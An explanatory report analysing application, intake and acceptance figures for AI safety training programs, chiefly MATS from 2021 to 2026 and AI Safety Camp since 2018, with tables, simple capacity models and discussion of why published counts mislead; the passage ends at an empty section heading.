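# Application and intake numbers of AI safety fellowships and training programs

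## What application and intake numbers can show

Short training programs are the usual way into AI safety, the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Nonprofits, university groups and AI companies run these programs, which range from introductory reading courses to paid research posts called fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) describes fellowships as the apparent default route into the field for researchers.

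An introductory course takes people with little background through set readings and discussions. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs the courses that other programs most often recommend to people they reject. In a research-project program, participants work part-time, often unpaid, under a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises the project and usually makes the final decision on whom to accept. Examples include AI Safety Camp and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which Kairos, an organization for early-career training, took over in SPAR's fifth round. A full-time fellowship pays people to do research for weeks or months. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) advertised ten weeks of mentorship, a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026).

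The categories of program are not sharply divided. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a comparison of rejection letters from about twenty organizations, puts SPAR and AI Safety Camp in the same tier as ERA's fellowship, and one reader replied that lumping part-time unpaid programs with a full-time paid one was "wild". The objection is fair when counting places, because a ten-week MATS place costs about $30,000 in stipend and computing alone if the fellow uses the whole budget, while one more seat in a reading group costs very little. The two kinds of program therefore run out of places at very different levels of interest.

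Historians of the field could simply count the people who work in it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) does so, and lists 70 technical organizations with 645 full-time-equivalent staff. But a staff count is a count of funded posts, and it leaves out everyone who wanted a post and found none. Intake has the same limitation, since it records the places somebody paid for. Applications come closer to what people wanted. The two can grow at very different speeds: *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay written from inside MATS, puts the growth of fellow applications there at 1.8 times a year and the growth of research talent in post at 1.25 times a year. If both rates held for three years, applications would grow almost sixfold while the workforce roughly doubled. (The essay's author warns that many of its claims have less support than they should, and it gives no working for either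 rate.)

### The terms, with one cohort as an example

An application count is the number of applications a program receives in one round, also called a cohort or edition. Intake is the number of people who take up a place, which can be lower than the number of offers because some people decline them. Capacity is the number of people a program could take in that round with its money, mentors and staff. The acceptance rate is offers or intake divided by applicants, and it means little without a definition of who counts as an applicant.

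A program's acceptance rate depends on which applicants are counted. For MATS's summer 2026 cohort, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026) lists 2,203 people who submitted the first form, 804 who reached the third and last stage, 189 whom mentors ranked, and 126 who received an offer. The acceptance rate was therefore 5.7% of everyone who applied, 15.7% of those who reached the last stage, or two thirds of those whom mentors ranked. MATS has two acceptance rates for its summer 2025 cohort for the same reason.

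Qualified demand, the number of applicants who meet a program's own bar, would be the most useful figure to have, but programs rarely publish it. For MATS, the 189 ranked applicants give a rough minimum, since at least one mentor thought each of them good enough to list. Of these, 63 ended up on the waiting list. The true number of qualified applicants is probably higher, because MATS cut 1,187 people by a composite score between the second and third stages, partly to leave mentors a manageable number of applications to read. Some of those people might have impressed a mentor if one had seen their applications.

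Not every rejected applicant counts as qualified demand. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training first, long shots, and people who applied to the wrong stream. Only the near misses would clearly have been admitted if there had been more places. Someone who applied to the wrong stream may count as qualified demand for a different program.

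### Intake as the smallest of three numbers

In a simple model, intake in a round is the smallest of qualified demand (Q), the slots that mentors offer (M), and the places that money and staff can support (P).

Intake = min(Q, M, P)

A hypothetical program has 25 mentors, who can each supervise two people, and a budget for 40 places. It has enough mentors for 50 people but can fund only 40, so its capacity is 40. If 30 good people apply, it takes all 30, and one more good applicant would mean one more participant. If 100 good people apply, it takes 40. Money is then the bottleneck, the one input whose increase would raise intake. Another mentor would not raise intake unless the budget covered more than 50 places.

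While Q is the smallest number, changes in intake over time reflect changes in qualified demand. Once capacity is the limit, intake stops responding to demand. A program with 40 places takes 40 people whether it has 41 good applicants or 400. The number of applications still responds to demand, because there is no cap on how many people can apply.

Suppose the same program runs three rounds, with applications doubling from each round to the next and places fixed at 40. In case A, the extra applicants are as good as the earlier ones, so one in five meets the bar in every round. In case B, none of the extra applicants meets the bar.

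| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Intake | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate (intake / applications) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Case A: applicants above the bar | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Case A: qualified applicants without a place | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Case B: applicants above the bar | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Case B: qualified applicants without a place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

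An outsider who sees only the top three rows cannot tell the cases apart. In the third round, the program turned away 120 qualified people in case A and none in case B. Suppose a donor pays for ten more places. In case A the program fills them all and intake rises to 50, at which point the number of mentors becomes the limit. In case B the ten places stay empty, or the program lowers its bar. A falling acceptance rate is therefore not enough to distinguish the cases, but seeing what happens when a program expands, or directly counting the applicants above the bar, would help.

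Something like case B may occur. Żurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and a few receive thousands of applications per cohort, yet many take fewer people than they have capacity for. She finds the same at a few governance and policy fellowships, where she thinks it may be a sign that applicants who meet the basic requirements are hard to find. The data were unpublished when she wrote, so her report is the only source for the claim so far. Other explanations are possible. She points out that reviewers with thousands of applications have very little time for each, and a program that overlooks good applicants will have both empty places and low apparent demand.

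A further explanation is that each mentor accepts only people who suit his or her own topic. Slots are therefore not interchangeable, and the model above overestimates intake. Intake is instead the sum, over mentors, of the smaller of two numbers: the mentor's slots and the qualified applicants who fit that mentor. This sum cannot exceed the total number of slots or of qualified applicants, and it is often below both. A program can therefore have unfilled slots and still turn away qualified people in the same round. For example, if an interpretability mentor with two slots has six suitable applicants and a policy mentor with two slots has one, the program fills three of its four slots and turns away four qualified applicants.

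Capacity is also not entirely fixed. ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance, accepted 31 people from 631 applications for one of its summer fellowships. This was more people than it had expected to take, which it attributed to the quality of the applications. Good applicants can therefore lead organizers to add at least a few places.

Over longer periods, capacity can grow along with demand, so the acceptance rate stays about the same. In the discussion below *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a Pivotal post encouraging people to apply to its research fellowship, the author guesses that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed about constant for two years because capacity had kept pace with interest. The author also mentions that Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If Pivotal's own rate held steady, its applications must have grown about two and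 a half times, which the rate alone would not show.

### How the counts mislead

The application counts used so far should not be taken at face value, partly because programs differ in what they count as an application. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 4 hours on MATS's general form, 13 on forms for particular streams and 5 on tests. A count of finished applications would therefore leave out people who submitted the general form but didn't put in about 18 more hours, while a count of first forms would include them.

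The same problem arises within one program when it redesigns its application process. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) records a 71% rise in completed applications, from 1,296 for one cohort to 2,210 for the next, in summer 2026. But summer 2026 was the first round with central review, and applicants picked their streams only at the third stage, after most people had dropped out, so some of the rise may come from a less demanding first step. The questions on the form can change as well. In MATS's figures, the share of applicants at doctoral level falls from 28% to 8% between those two cohorts, but the summer categories cover only 75% of applicants, so the two shares may not be comparable.

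Application counts can exceed the number of people who applied. Duplicate records made little difference in MATS's summer 2026 funnel, where seven people appeared twice and 2,210 applications became 2,203 applicants. Adding up the track totals overcounts people by much more, because an applicant could choose several tracks. The five totals add up to 3,465, more than one and a half times the number of people. The same overcounting can happen in programs that take separate applications for each mentor or project. Pivotal tells applicants that they probably improve their chances by applying to more mentors, at 15 to 90 minutes each. A total across programs also counts one person as often as that person applies. Answers are easy to reuse, and yeedrag recommends polishing the MATS form and mostly copying it into the others.

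Repeat applicants can make application totals rise over time even when new interest doesn't. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, or 26%, had applied in an earlier round. If a program attracts 1,000 new applicants every round and accepts 100, and a quarter of those rejected apply again the next round, it will receive 1,000 applications, then 1,225, then about 1,280, and settle near 1,300. Returning applicants shouldn't be counted as new interest each time, but they do make up a disproportionate part of qualified demand, since mentors ranked 15.2% of them against 6.2% of first-timers.

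Programs also change who can apply and how often. For autumn 2026, MATS added one track for founders and field-builders and another for biosecurity, and moved to three fellowships a year. Each new track brings in people who had no reason to apply before, and a third round raises the yearly total even if each round stays the same size.

Advertising has a similar effect, and outsiders can seldom measure it. In a job advertisement, Kairos lists recruitment and outreach as the first duty of the post and immediately adds that applications have doubled from round to round in every cohort it has run. This is weak evidence that interest in AI safety doubled, because many of the new applicants may have been interested for years and only now heard of the program. In September 2026, Kairos wrote that interest had increased substantially, citing sharp rises in applications at other organizations as well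 as its own. That is better evidence, since one program's outreach is unlikely to explain all the rises, though several programs can expand their outreach in the same year. Determining whether the rises followed AI capability news would require knowing when each application window opened and closed.

Most of these faults inflate the count, but at least one lowers it. Pivotal wrote its post partly because it feared that very promising people would see a rate of 3.5% and not apply, and a commenter who reported being demotivated by such odds argued for spending the time on applications more likely to succeed. Low acceptance rates can thus deter some qualified people from applying, while giving determined applicants a reason to apply to more programs. A total count of applications combines these two effects.

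### Who publishes what

Almost every figure comes from the program it describes, and some programs publish far more than others. MATS publishes the most, including the stage-by-stage analysis of its 2026 selection and, on its *Summer 2025* page, the numbers of fellows, mentors and mentor applicants. Others release figures in announcements. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports 240 applications for 14 fellows, a rise of 35% on the first cohort in 2025. It cites the amount of high-quality proposals as a sign of rapidly growing interest, though two cohorts are weak evidence of a trend. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports 10 fellows and an acceptance rate of around 1 in 100 for a fellowship it supported in Cape Town. That suggests about 1,000 applicants, but the rate is rounded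 so loosely that the number could almost as easily be 700 or 1,500.

Applications to MATS fell twice across the five cohorts in its series, once by about a quarter, from 1,184 completed applications to 878. Programs have an obvious motive to announce record years but not poor ones, so a reader who collected only press announcements would probably conclude that applications to AI safety programs never go down.

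No outside body audits or pools these numbers, whereas some older fields have central reporting. The AAMC, the association of American medical schools, publishes separate counts of applicants, first-time applicants, people accepted and people who enrolled, so readers can account for repeat applicants and see the gap between offers and intake. The Common App, a shared form for American college admissions, reports both applicants and applications in its yearly *End of Season Report*, with ten years of context. Its updates during the season cover only returning institutions, so that the addition of new member colleges is not mistaken for growth in demand. AI safety has added programs quickly, but its numbers have no similar correction. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions that a shared database of applicants is in preparation but not yet public. For now, even a careful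 review depends on who publishes and what they choose to report, and Żurek warns that hers relies heavily on a few prolific sources, especially MATS.

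## MATS: applicants, places and mentors from 2021 to 2026

MATS began in late 2021 with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and no application form. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) wanted more people to work on alignment theory, meaning reasoning from first principles instead of running experiments. It asked the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course that grew into BlueDot Impact, to name promising participants, then interviewed them and paid those it chose to study ten hours a week for six weeks. Each participant finished by writing a blog post that explained and extended an existing piece of research, and Hubinger used the posts to decide who would go on to two months of research. In December 2021 SERI expected 10 to 15 posts, so the six-week program probably had about that many participants.

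About five of them reached the research stage. One was Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of MATS. He gave his account in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from shortly before MATS's January 2026 deadline. He credits Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding the program. Both left early on, Zhang to help start the Center for AI Safety. Kidd and Christian Smith took over.

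Anyone could apply starting with the summer 2022 round. SERI (2022) named six mentors for that round, and applicants had to answer separate questions for each mentor they wanted to work with. The deadline moved from 15 May to 22 May. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows (then called scholars) and seven mentors for this first full-scale cohort. For the following winter, SERI (2022) listed 17 mentors and described the program as a joint initiative with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made three grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for MATS.

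SERI MATS (2023) still used SERI's name in its call for the summer 2023 cohort, which had a deadline of 7 May. In their retrospective on that cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) called the program "MATS, formerly SERI MATS". Kidd says that he and Smith later formed a separate nonprofit because MATS had outgrown its fiscal sponsor, an organization that holds money for projects with no legal identity of their own. He gives only a rough date for this, a couple of years after he joined. The initials no longer stand for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and theory is now one of several tracks.

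### The cohorts side by side

For later cohorts, deadlines come from calls for applications, such as those by MATS (2024) for winter 2024–25 and MATS (2026) for summer 2026, and from MATS's *Program Overview*. Counts come mostly from retrospectives and from cohort pages like MATS's *Summer 2026*. The cohort pages *Winter 2026* and *Autumn 2026* give no counts of applicants, places or mentors. A dash in the table marks a figure that none of these sources gives.

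| Cohort | Application window | Applicants | Places | Mentors | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (trial) | By nomination | — | About 5 | 1 | — | SERI; The Cognitive Revolution |
| Summer 2022 | To 22 May 2022 | — | 31 | 7 | 33% | SERI; MATS; Kidd |
| Winter 2022–23 | 24 Sept to 24 Oct 2022 | — | — | 17 listed | — | SERI |
| Summer 2023 | To 7 May 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 15% (69 accepted for training) | SERI MATS; Rocket and colleagues |
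| Winter 2023–24 | — | 429 | 63 | 20 | 15% | MATS |
| Summer 2024 | To 7 April 2024 | — | — | 40 listed | — | MATS (deadline) |
| Winter 2024–25 | To 6 Oct 2024 | — | 77 | 38 | — | MATS; MATS |
| Summer 2025 | Early round to 24 Nov 2024, main round from Jan 2025 | — | 98 | 57 | 4.3% of first forms, about 7% of complete applications | MATS; MATS; Kidd |
| Winter 2026 | — | 1,296 completed | — | — | — | MATS |
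| Summer 2026 | To 18 Jan 2026 | 2,203 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 5.7% (126 offers) | MATS; MATS; MATS |
| Autumn 2026 | 12 May to 7 June 2026 | — | — | — | — | MATS; MATS |
| Winter 2027 | To 6 Sept 2026 | — | — | — | — | MATS |

If the 31 fellows in summer 2022 were 33% of applicants, about 94 people applied. The missing intake figure for winter 2022–23 can be estimated from an alumni survey by MATS (2024). Its 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni of the first four programs, which implies about 157 alumni. Subtracting five for the trial, 31 for summer 2022 and 60 for summer 2023 leaves about 60 for that winter, or somewhat fewer if MATS counts everyone in the trial as an alumnus.

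The figure of 1,296 for winter 2026 comes from the same five-cohort series as the fall from 1,184 completed applications to 878. The series falls twice. If it covers the five most recent consecutive cohorts, only one order fits Kidd's acceptance rate of about 7% for summer 2025: 1,184 for summer 2024, 878 for winter 2024–25, and more than 1,296 for summer 2025. (If the 878 belonged to summer 2025, that cohort's acceptance rate would be 11%.) On this reading, applications have dropped every winter since 2023, perhaps because students are free in the summer, and it makes sense to compare summers only with other summers.

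The number of places in summer 2024 can't be reliably worked out from MATS's total. MATS counted 446 fellows in all when it opened applications for summer 2026. Subtracting the other cohorts leaves only about 50 for summer 2024, which would make it smaller than the winter cohorts before and after it, even though it had 40 mentors. The total probably counts people who returned for a second cohort only once, which would make the result of the subtraction too low.

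The two 15% rates in the table measure different things. In summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants into a month of online training. Two mentors then filtered their scholars again, and 60 people, or 13% of applicants, reached the research phase. The next winter's 15% is the share of applicants admitted to the research phase. That share rose slightly from 13% because MATS took three more people from 32 fewer applicants. Several changes between the two rounds could have discouraged applicants. MATS had lowered the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two programs of its own that winter. MATS heard of one person who had stayed away because of the stipend, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

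Acceptance rates also differ between mentors, which a single rate for the whole program doesn't show. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors in summer 2023 accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants. The mentor at 0% received no applications that met their standards. In winter 2023–24 the range was 2.6% to 33%.

### How MATS selected its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of a MATS selection round is an analysis of the summer 2026 funnel. It has no named author and is on a separate website from MATS's own, but it is fairly safe to infer that MATS produced it. Its stated purpose is to evaluate that round and help design the autumn one, and it uses individual application records, which only someone at MATS, or someone given the data by MATS, could have had.

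Before MATS introduced central review, each stream (a research agenda led by one or more mentors) reviewed its own applicants. In the new process, applicants first described their background, experience and motivation and selected the research tracks that interested them. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar and suggested suitable streams for the rest. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed this screen.

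At the second stage, a language model graded each applicant's materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades as follows:

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding the grades into a composite score, MATS multiplied the research-skills grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams in question, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A hypothetical applicant graded 8 out of 10 on everything would get a composite of 8.0 with directly relevant experience, 7.4 with adjacent experience, and 6.4 with distant experience. An accomplished researcher from a distant field therefore lost a fifth of the composite, while mathematics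 counted for only 7% of it (0.35 × 0.20). Given how many people competed for each place, this penalty probably decided many cases.

This composite removed 1,187 of the 1,991 people, more than any other step. MATS says about the top 600 advanced, but 804 people reached the third stage. The most likely explanation is that the 600 refers to the empirical track, from which 638 people advanced, and that the others came through the smaller tracks, for which the analysis gives no formula.

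Mentors became involved at the third stage, when the 804 remaining applicants applied to particular streams. The streams invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189, fewer than two for each of the roughly 100 mentors. Of those ranked, 126 received offers.

| Track chosen on the first form | Applied | Reached stage 3 | Ranked | Offered | Offers / applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
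| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The rows overlap because applicants could tick more than one track. Someone who ticked both Empirical and Theory and then received an offer from an empirical stream counts as an offer in both rows, so the 126 offers add up to 186 in the table. The last column therefore shows how likely people who ticked a track were to get an offer from any stream, which may differ from the chance of getting into that track.

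The written takeaways in the analysis don't always match its numbers, and the numbers are safer to use where they differ. Compute Infrastructure had the lowest pass rate of all five tracks at three of the four steps, and Theory led only at the step where streams ranked people, with 33% against 23% for Empirical. Yet one takeaway says that Theory and Compute Infrastructure applicants passed through most stages at higher rates than Empirical ones. The counts show that 23.5% of third-stage applicants ended up ranked, while another takeaway puts the share at about 30%.

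### Whether applications grew between summer 2025 and summer 2026

MATS has published no applicant count for summer 2025, so any comparison with the year after has to start from an acceptance rate. Kidd gives two, 4.3% of the people who submitted the first form and about 7% of those who completed every stage. Dividing the cohort's 98 places by each rate gives:

98 / 0.043 ≈ 2,280 first-stage applicants

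98 / 0.07 = 1,400 complete applications

Summer 2026 had 2,203 applicants, a fall of about 3% from the larger figure or a rise of 57% from the smaller one.

The figures of 2,203 and 1,400 applicants are not comparable. The 1,400 had filled in the first form and then applied to particular mentors, which could take many hours. MATS removed 1,399 of the 2,203 before the third stage, so they never had the chance to do the same. The 804 who reached that stage can't be used as a count of complete applications either, because MATS decided how many people to advance.

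The comparison with 2,280 is fairer, since both figures count people who submitted a first form, but the forms differed. MATS told applicants that it had shortened the application for summer 2026 and that most people finished in one to two hours, whereas yeedrag had spent four hours on the general form the round before. A shorter form should attract more applicants, so the number of people willing to fill in a longer one may well have fallen. On the other hand, recruitment for summer 2025 lasted longer, with an early round in the autumn and a main round from January, which should have raised that summer's count by giving people more chances to apply.

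The 2,280 is also uncertain, because it assumes that the 4.3% refers to people who took up places. If it refers to offers, and some people declined theirs, the true count was higher. On the podcast, Kidd said that "around 5% of people, maybe 4%" were accepted from the intake form for what he called the last program. If he meant summer 2025, there were between 1,960 and 2,450 applicants, and the change over the year was between plus 12% and minus 10%. Even a 12% rise is far below the 70% a year that Kidd had reported a few months before.

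The best available evidence suggests that first-stage applications to MATS hardly grew in the year to January 2026. This estimate covers one program in one year and relies on a rounded percentage. MATS could confirm or correct it by publishing how many people submitted the first form for summer 2025.

### Growth since summer 2023

Summer 2023 is the earliest cohort with a published applicant count. The average yearly growth factor from then to summer 2026 is the cube root of the total growth factor, which for applicants is (2,203 / 461)^(1/3) ≈ 1.68.

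| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 2,203 | 1.7 times |
| Places | 60 | 120 (planned) | 1.3 times |
| Mentors | 15 | 100 (planned) | 1.9 times |
| Applicants per place | 7.7 | 18.4 | 1.3 times |

MATS doubled its places in three years, but the number of applicants rose almost fivefold, so an applicant's chance of getting in fell by more than half.

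Kidd has given several growth rates for applications. In September 2025, he put the increase at 70% a year in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) and asked whether AI safety as a whole was growing at that rate. *AI safety undervalues founders* gives a growth factor of 1.8 a year, and on the podcast he said 1.4 to 1.7, "depending upon how you slice it". Starting from 461 applicants, three years of growth would lead to 1,265 at a factor of 1.4, 2,265 at 1.7 and 2,689 at 1.8. The actual number was 2,203, close to the prediction from 1.7, which Kidd published before the summer 2026 applications had closed.

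The agreement is partly luck, because the 461 and the 2,203 are counts of different things. Applicants in 2023 generally had to complete what Rocket and colleagues call rigorous questions and tasks, set by the mentors, and the program knew that this discouraged some promising people. The nearest equivalent in summer 2025 is the roughly 1,400 complete applications. Growth from 461 to 1,400 in two years is a factor of 1.74 a year, so Kidd's rate is about right through summer 2025 when similar counts are compared. First-stage applications were roughly flat over the following year, which is hidden when the growth is averaged over three years.

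The low end of Kidd's range is also easy to reproduce. Applications grew by a factor of 1.5 a year over the two and a half years from summer 2023 to winter 2026, when MATS received 1,296 completed applications. From summer 2022, when about 94 people seem to have applied, to summer 2026, they grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. This rate is higher because the starting number was so small.

On the podcast Kidd also said that MATS had been "growing two X per year over our entire history". He was comparing the sizes of organizations, so he may have meant staff. The claim is true of places only if the count starts with the five-person trial. From the first open cohort in summer 2022, places grew by a factor of 1.4 a year.

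### More mentors, with fewer fellows each

In summer 2022, MATS was mostly looking for senior researchers willing to help, and it accepted all seven mentors who applied. For winter 2026, it accepted 27% of mentor applicants.

The drop was uneven. According to a MATS post on how it selects mentors, 87 people applied to mentor in winter 2024–25. They asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to have places for 80. Twelve advisers from research nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers rated the applicants from 1 to 10, and most applicants got ratings from several advisers. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research topics. It selected 38 mentors, or 44% of applicants.

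| Track, winter 2024–25 | Mentor applicants | Mentors accepted | Share accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight & control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance & strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

(The mentor applicants add up to 86, one short of MATS's total.) Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had the most applicants and the lowest share accepted. Its accepted mentors received an average of 2.6 scholars each, more than in any other track.

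MATS took 77 scholars against a target of 80, although mentors had asked for nearly three times as many as the target. Some of the mentors it chose took fewer scholars than it offered them, and MATS then tried to give the spare places to other mentors and to people on the mentor waiting list. Places can therefore go unused late in a round even while applicants and mentors are waiting.

For summer 2025, MATS had 115 mentor applicants and 57 mentors, so it accepted about half, assuming all 57 had applied. The rate fell to 27% for winter 2026. One reason may be that MATS had recently launched its first open round of mentor applications, as Kidd said on the podcast. A public call brings in people whom an expression-of-interest form would have missed. The number of mentors that winter is unknown. If it was between the 57 of summer 2025 and the 100 planned for the next cohort, a 27% rate implies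 between about 210 and 370 applicants, up from 115. Kidd estimated the yearly growth in mentor applications at 2.2 times in *AI safety undervalues founders* and around 1.5 times on the podcast.

The number of fellows per mentor has fallen with almost every cohort for which both figures exist. It was 4.4 in summer 2022, 4.0 a year later, and 3.2 in winter 2023–24 (or 2.7, since MATS gives the number of mentors that winter as both 20 and 23). It fell to 2.0 in winter 2024–25 and 1.7 in summer 2025, and the planned numbers for summer 2026 give 1.2.

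MATS limits how many fellows each mentor gets, so a fall in that number doesn't mean that mentors want fewer. The 87 mentors who applied for winter 2024–25 asked for an average of 2.6 scholars each. Since at least summer 2023, when funding limited the size of the cohort, MATS has given each place to the mentor with whom it expected one more scholar to do the most good, up to the maximum that mentor had requested. Rocket and colleagues explain that a new mentor's first scholar could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Because the number of mentors has grown 1.9 times a year and the number of places only 1.3 times, a rule like this leaves mentors with fewer fellows each on average.

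An average of 2.0 scholars per mentor also understates how many scholars typically share a mentor. In winter 2024–25, the median scholar had a mentor with three scholars. Large streams contain more people, so a scholar is more likely to be in one, even if most mentors run small streams. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, has worked with about 60 MATS scholars over the years.

Shared supervision makes the latest ratio especially hard to interpret. MATS describes a "megastream" for summer 2026 in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations share one application form. Dozens of them pitch projects in the first week, fellows list their preferences, and each project gets a primary mentor and sometimes co-mentors. If MATS counts every co-mentor among its 100 mentors, each primary mentor is responsible for more than 1.2 fellows on average, and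 some of the fall in the ratio since 2023 comes from listing more mentors per project.

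## AI Safety Camp: participants and budgets since 2018

AI Safety Camp held its first edition in April 2018, more than three years before MATS began. It puts people into small teams that each work on one AI safety project. The camp has mostly run without established mentors, whereas MATS plans for about one mentor per fellow. Since 2020, nearly every edition has taken place online and part-time. In early 2024, while running their largest edition up to then, the organizers announced that they were out of money and that the camp might close.

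### How the format changed

Linda Linsefors started the camp because she wanted other people to do AI safety research with. She and her co-author recount that the organizers planned a small pilot in a 12-person apartment in Gran Canaria, but booked an entire hostel after receiving 32 applications. Participants proposed projects and formed five teams around the most popular topics. They spent about six weeks reading about their topics and then ten days working together. The organizers also looked for senior researchers to advise the teams, but many replied slowly, and it was hard to know whom to ask before the teams had chosen their topics.

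Remmelt Ellen, who has helped with every edition, wrote in a comment on the essay *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* that in the camps that followed, at most a few teams per camp got a suitable mentor and the rest got a list of people they could contact. For the sixth edition, in 2022, mentors instead picked research problems first and people then applied to work on them. The seventh, according to Ellen, was an in-person retreat for a handful of invited researchers.

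The current format dates from the eighth edition, in 2023. A research lead (now called a project lead) submits a proposal, which the organizers help improve. The lead then interviews applicants, picks a team and runs the project for about three months. In the comments on the organizers' 2024 post *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors explains that a lead doesn't have to be a mentor. Leads have to plan a project and take an active part in it, and she thinks far more people can do that than can mentor. The change also took most of the selection work away from the organizers. In 2022 the camp interviewed 81 of its 229 applicants, while in 2025 the leads interviewed 258.

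### The editions side by side

Most of the figures below come from AI Safety Camp's own statistics. From the eighth edition on, the table's figures for applicants, acceptances and participants cover only team members, because leads apply separately.

| Edition | Dates | Applicants | Accepted | Joined | Projects | Organizers | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Gran Canaria | Apr 2018 | 31 | 27 (87%) | 20 | 5 | 6 | €11,572 |
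| 2, near Prague | Oct 2018 | 57 | 37 (65%) | 27 | 10 | 6 | €14,762 |
| 3, Madrid | Apr–May 2019 | 69 | 40 (58%) | 28 | 9 | 8 | About €21,000 |
| 4, online | May 2020 | 36 | 32 (89%) | 24 | 6 | 7 | $11,162 |
| 5, online | Jan–May 2021 | 39 | 23 (59%) | 22 | 12 | 5 | $10,191 |
| 6, online | Jan–June 2022 | 229 | 49 (21%) | 45 | 13 | 4 | $3,013, operations only |
| 7, near Prague | Oct 2022 | By invitation | 12 | 11 | 3 | 2 | About $24,000 |
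| 8, online | Mar–June 2023 | 219 | 81 (37%) | 65 | 16 | 3 | $31,433 |
| 9, online | Jan–Apr 2024 | 240 | 156 (65%) | 122 | 29 | 2 | $93,760 |
| 10, online | Jan–Apr 2025 | 418 | 173 (41%) | 156 | 31 | 3 | — |
| 11, online | Jan–Apr 2026 | — | — | — | 27 to 29 | 2 | — |

The table omits costs for the tenth edition because the statistics list exactly the same amounts as for the ninth and include a note that some fields still need to be filled in.

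In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of the camp, alumnus Gavin Leech recalled that it admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018. This roughly matches the first of that year's two camps, which accepted 27 of 31 applicants (87%) according to the statistics, or 25 of 32 (78%) according to Linsefors's report. The second camp accepted 65%. Leech thought the rate could be so high only because few people outside a serious core applied at the time. The fourth edition, which the pandemic forced online, accepted 89%.

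The organizers counted 251 participants in the first eight editions. The intakes of those editions sum to 242, or 256 with the eighth edition's 14 research leads, so the organizers' total is about right whether or not it includes the leads.

For the ninth edition, Linsefors gave a total of 159 participants when it ended, while the warning a few months earlier gave 130, in 26 projects, and another post by the organizers gave 150. Most of the difference probably comes from whether project leads are counted. Holton and Yagudin use 130 for participants who weren't leads, and adding one lead for each of the 29 projects makes 159. The statistics list 122 team members instead of 130, which makes 151 with the 29 leads. The organizers also note that five projects were canceled and two split, which would leave the 26 in the warning. By the end, 108 team members remained.

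The tenth edition had 156 team members and 31 leads, or 187 people, and overtook the ninth as the largest. Over ten editions, the camp has filled about 590 places. It counts about 39 repeat attendees, so the number of different people is lower.

Applications to join a team in the eleventh AI Safety Camp were due on 23 November 2025, but the camp has not published how many people applied or took part. Sources also differ on the number of projects. A third-party listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, gives 27. The organizers' fundraising page from before the edition implies 29, since Robert Kralisch had accepted 19 research projects and Ellen expected 10 that campaign or do research for slowing or stopping AI development.

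AI Safety Camp is raising money for a twelfth edition. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked donors for at least $20,000 by 6 March 2026, with a goal of $90,000. Nobody had pledged anything with 41 days to go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had offered to match donations through the end of March.

### From leftover grants to crowdfunding

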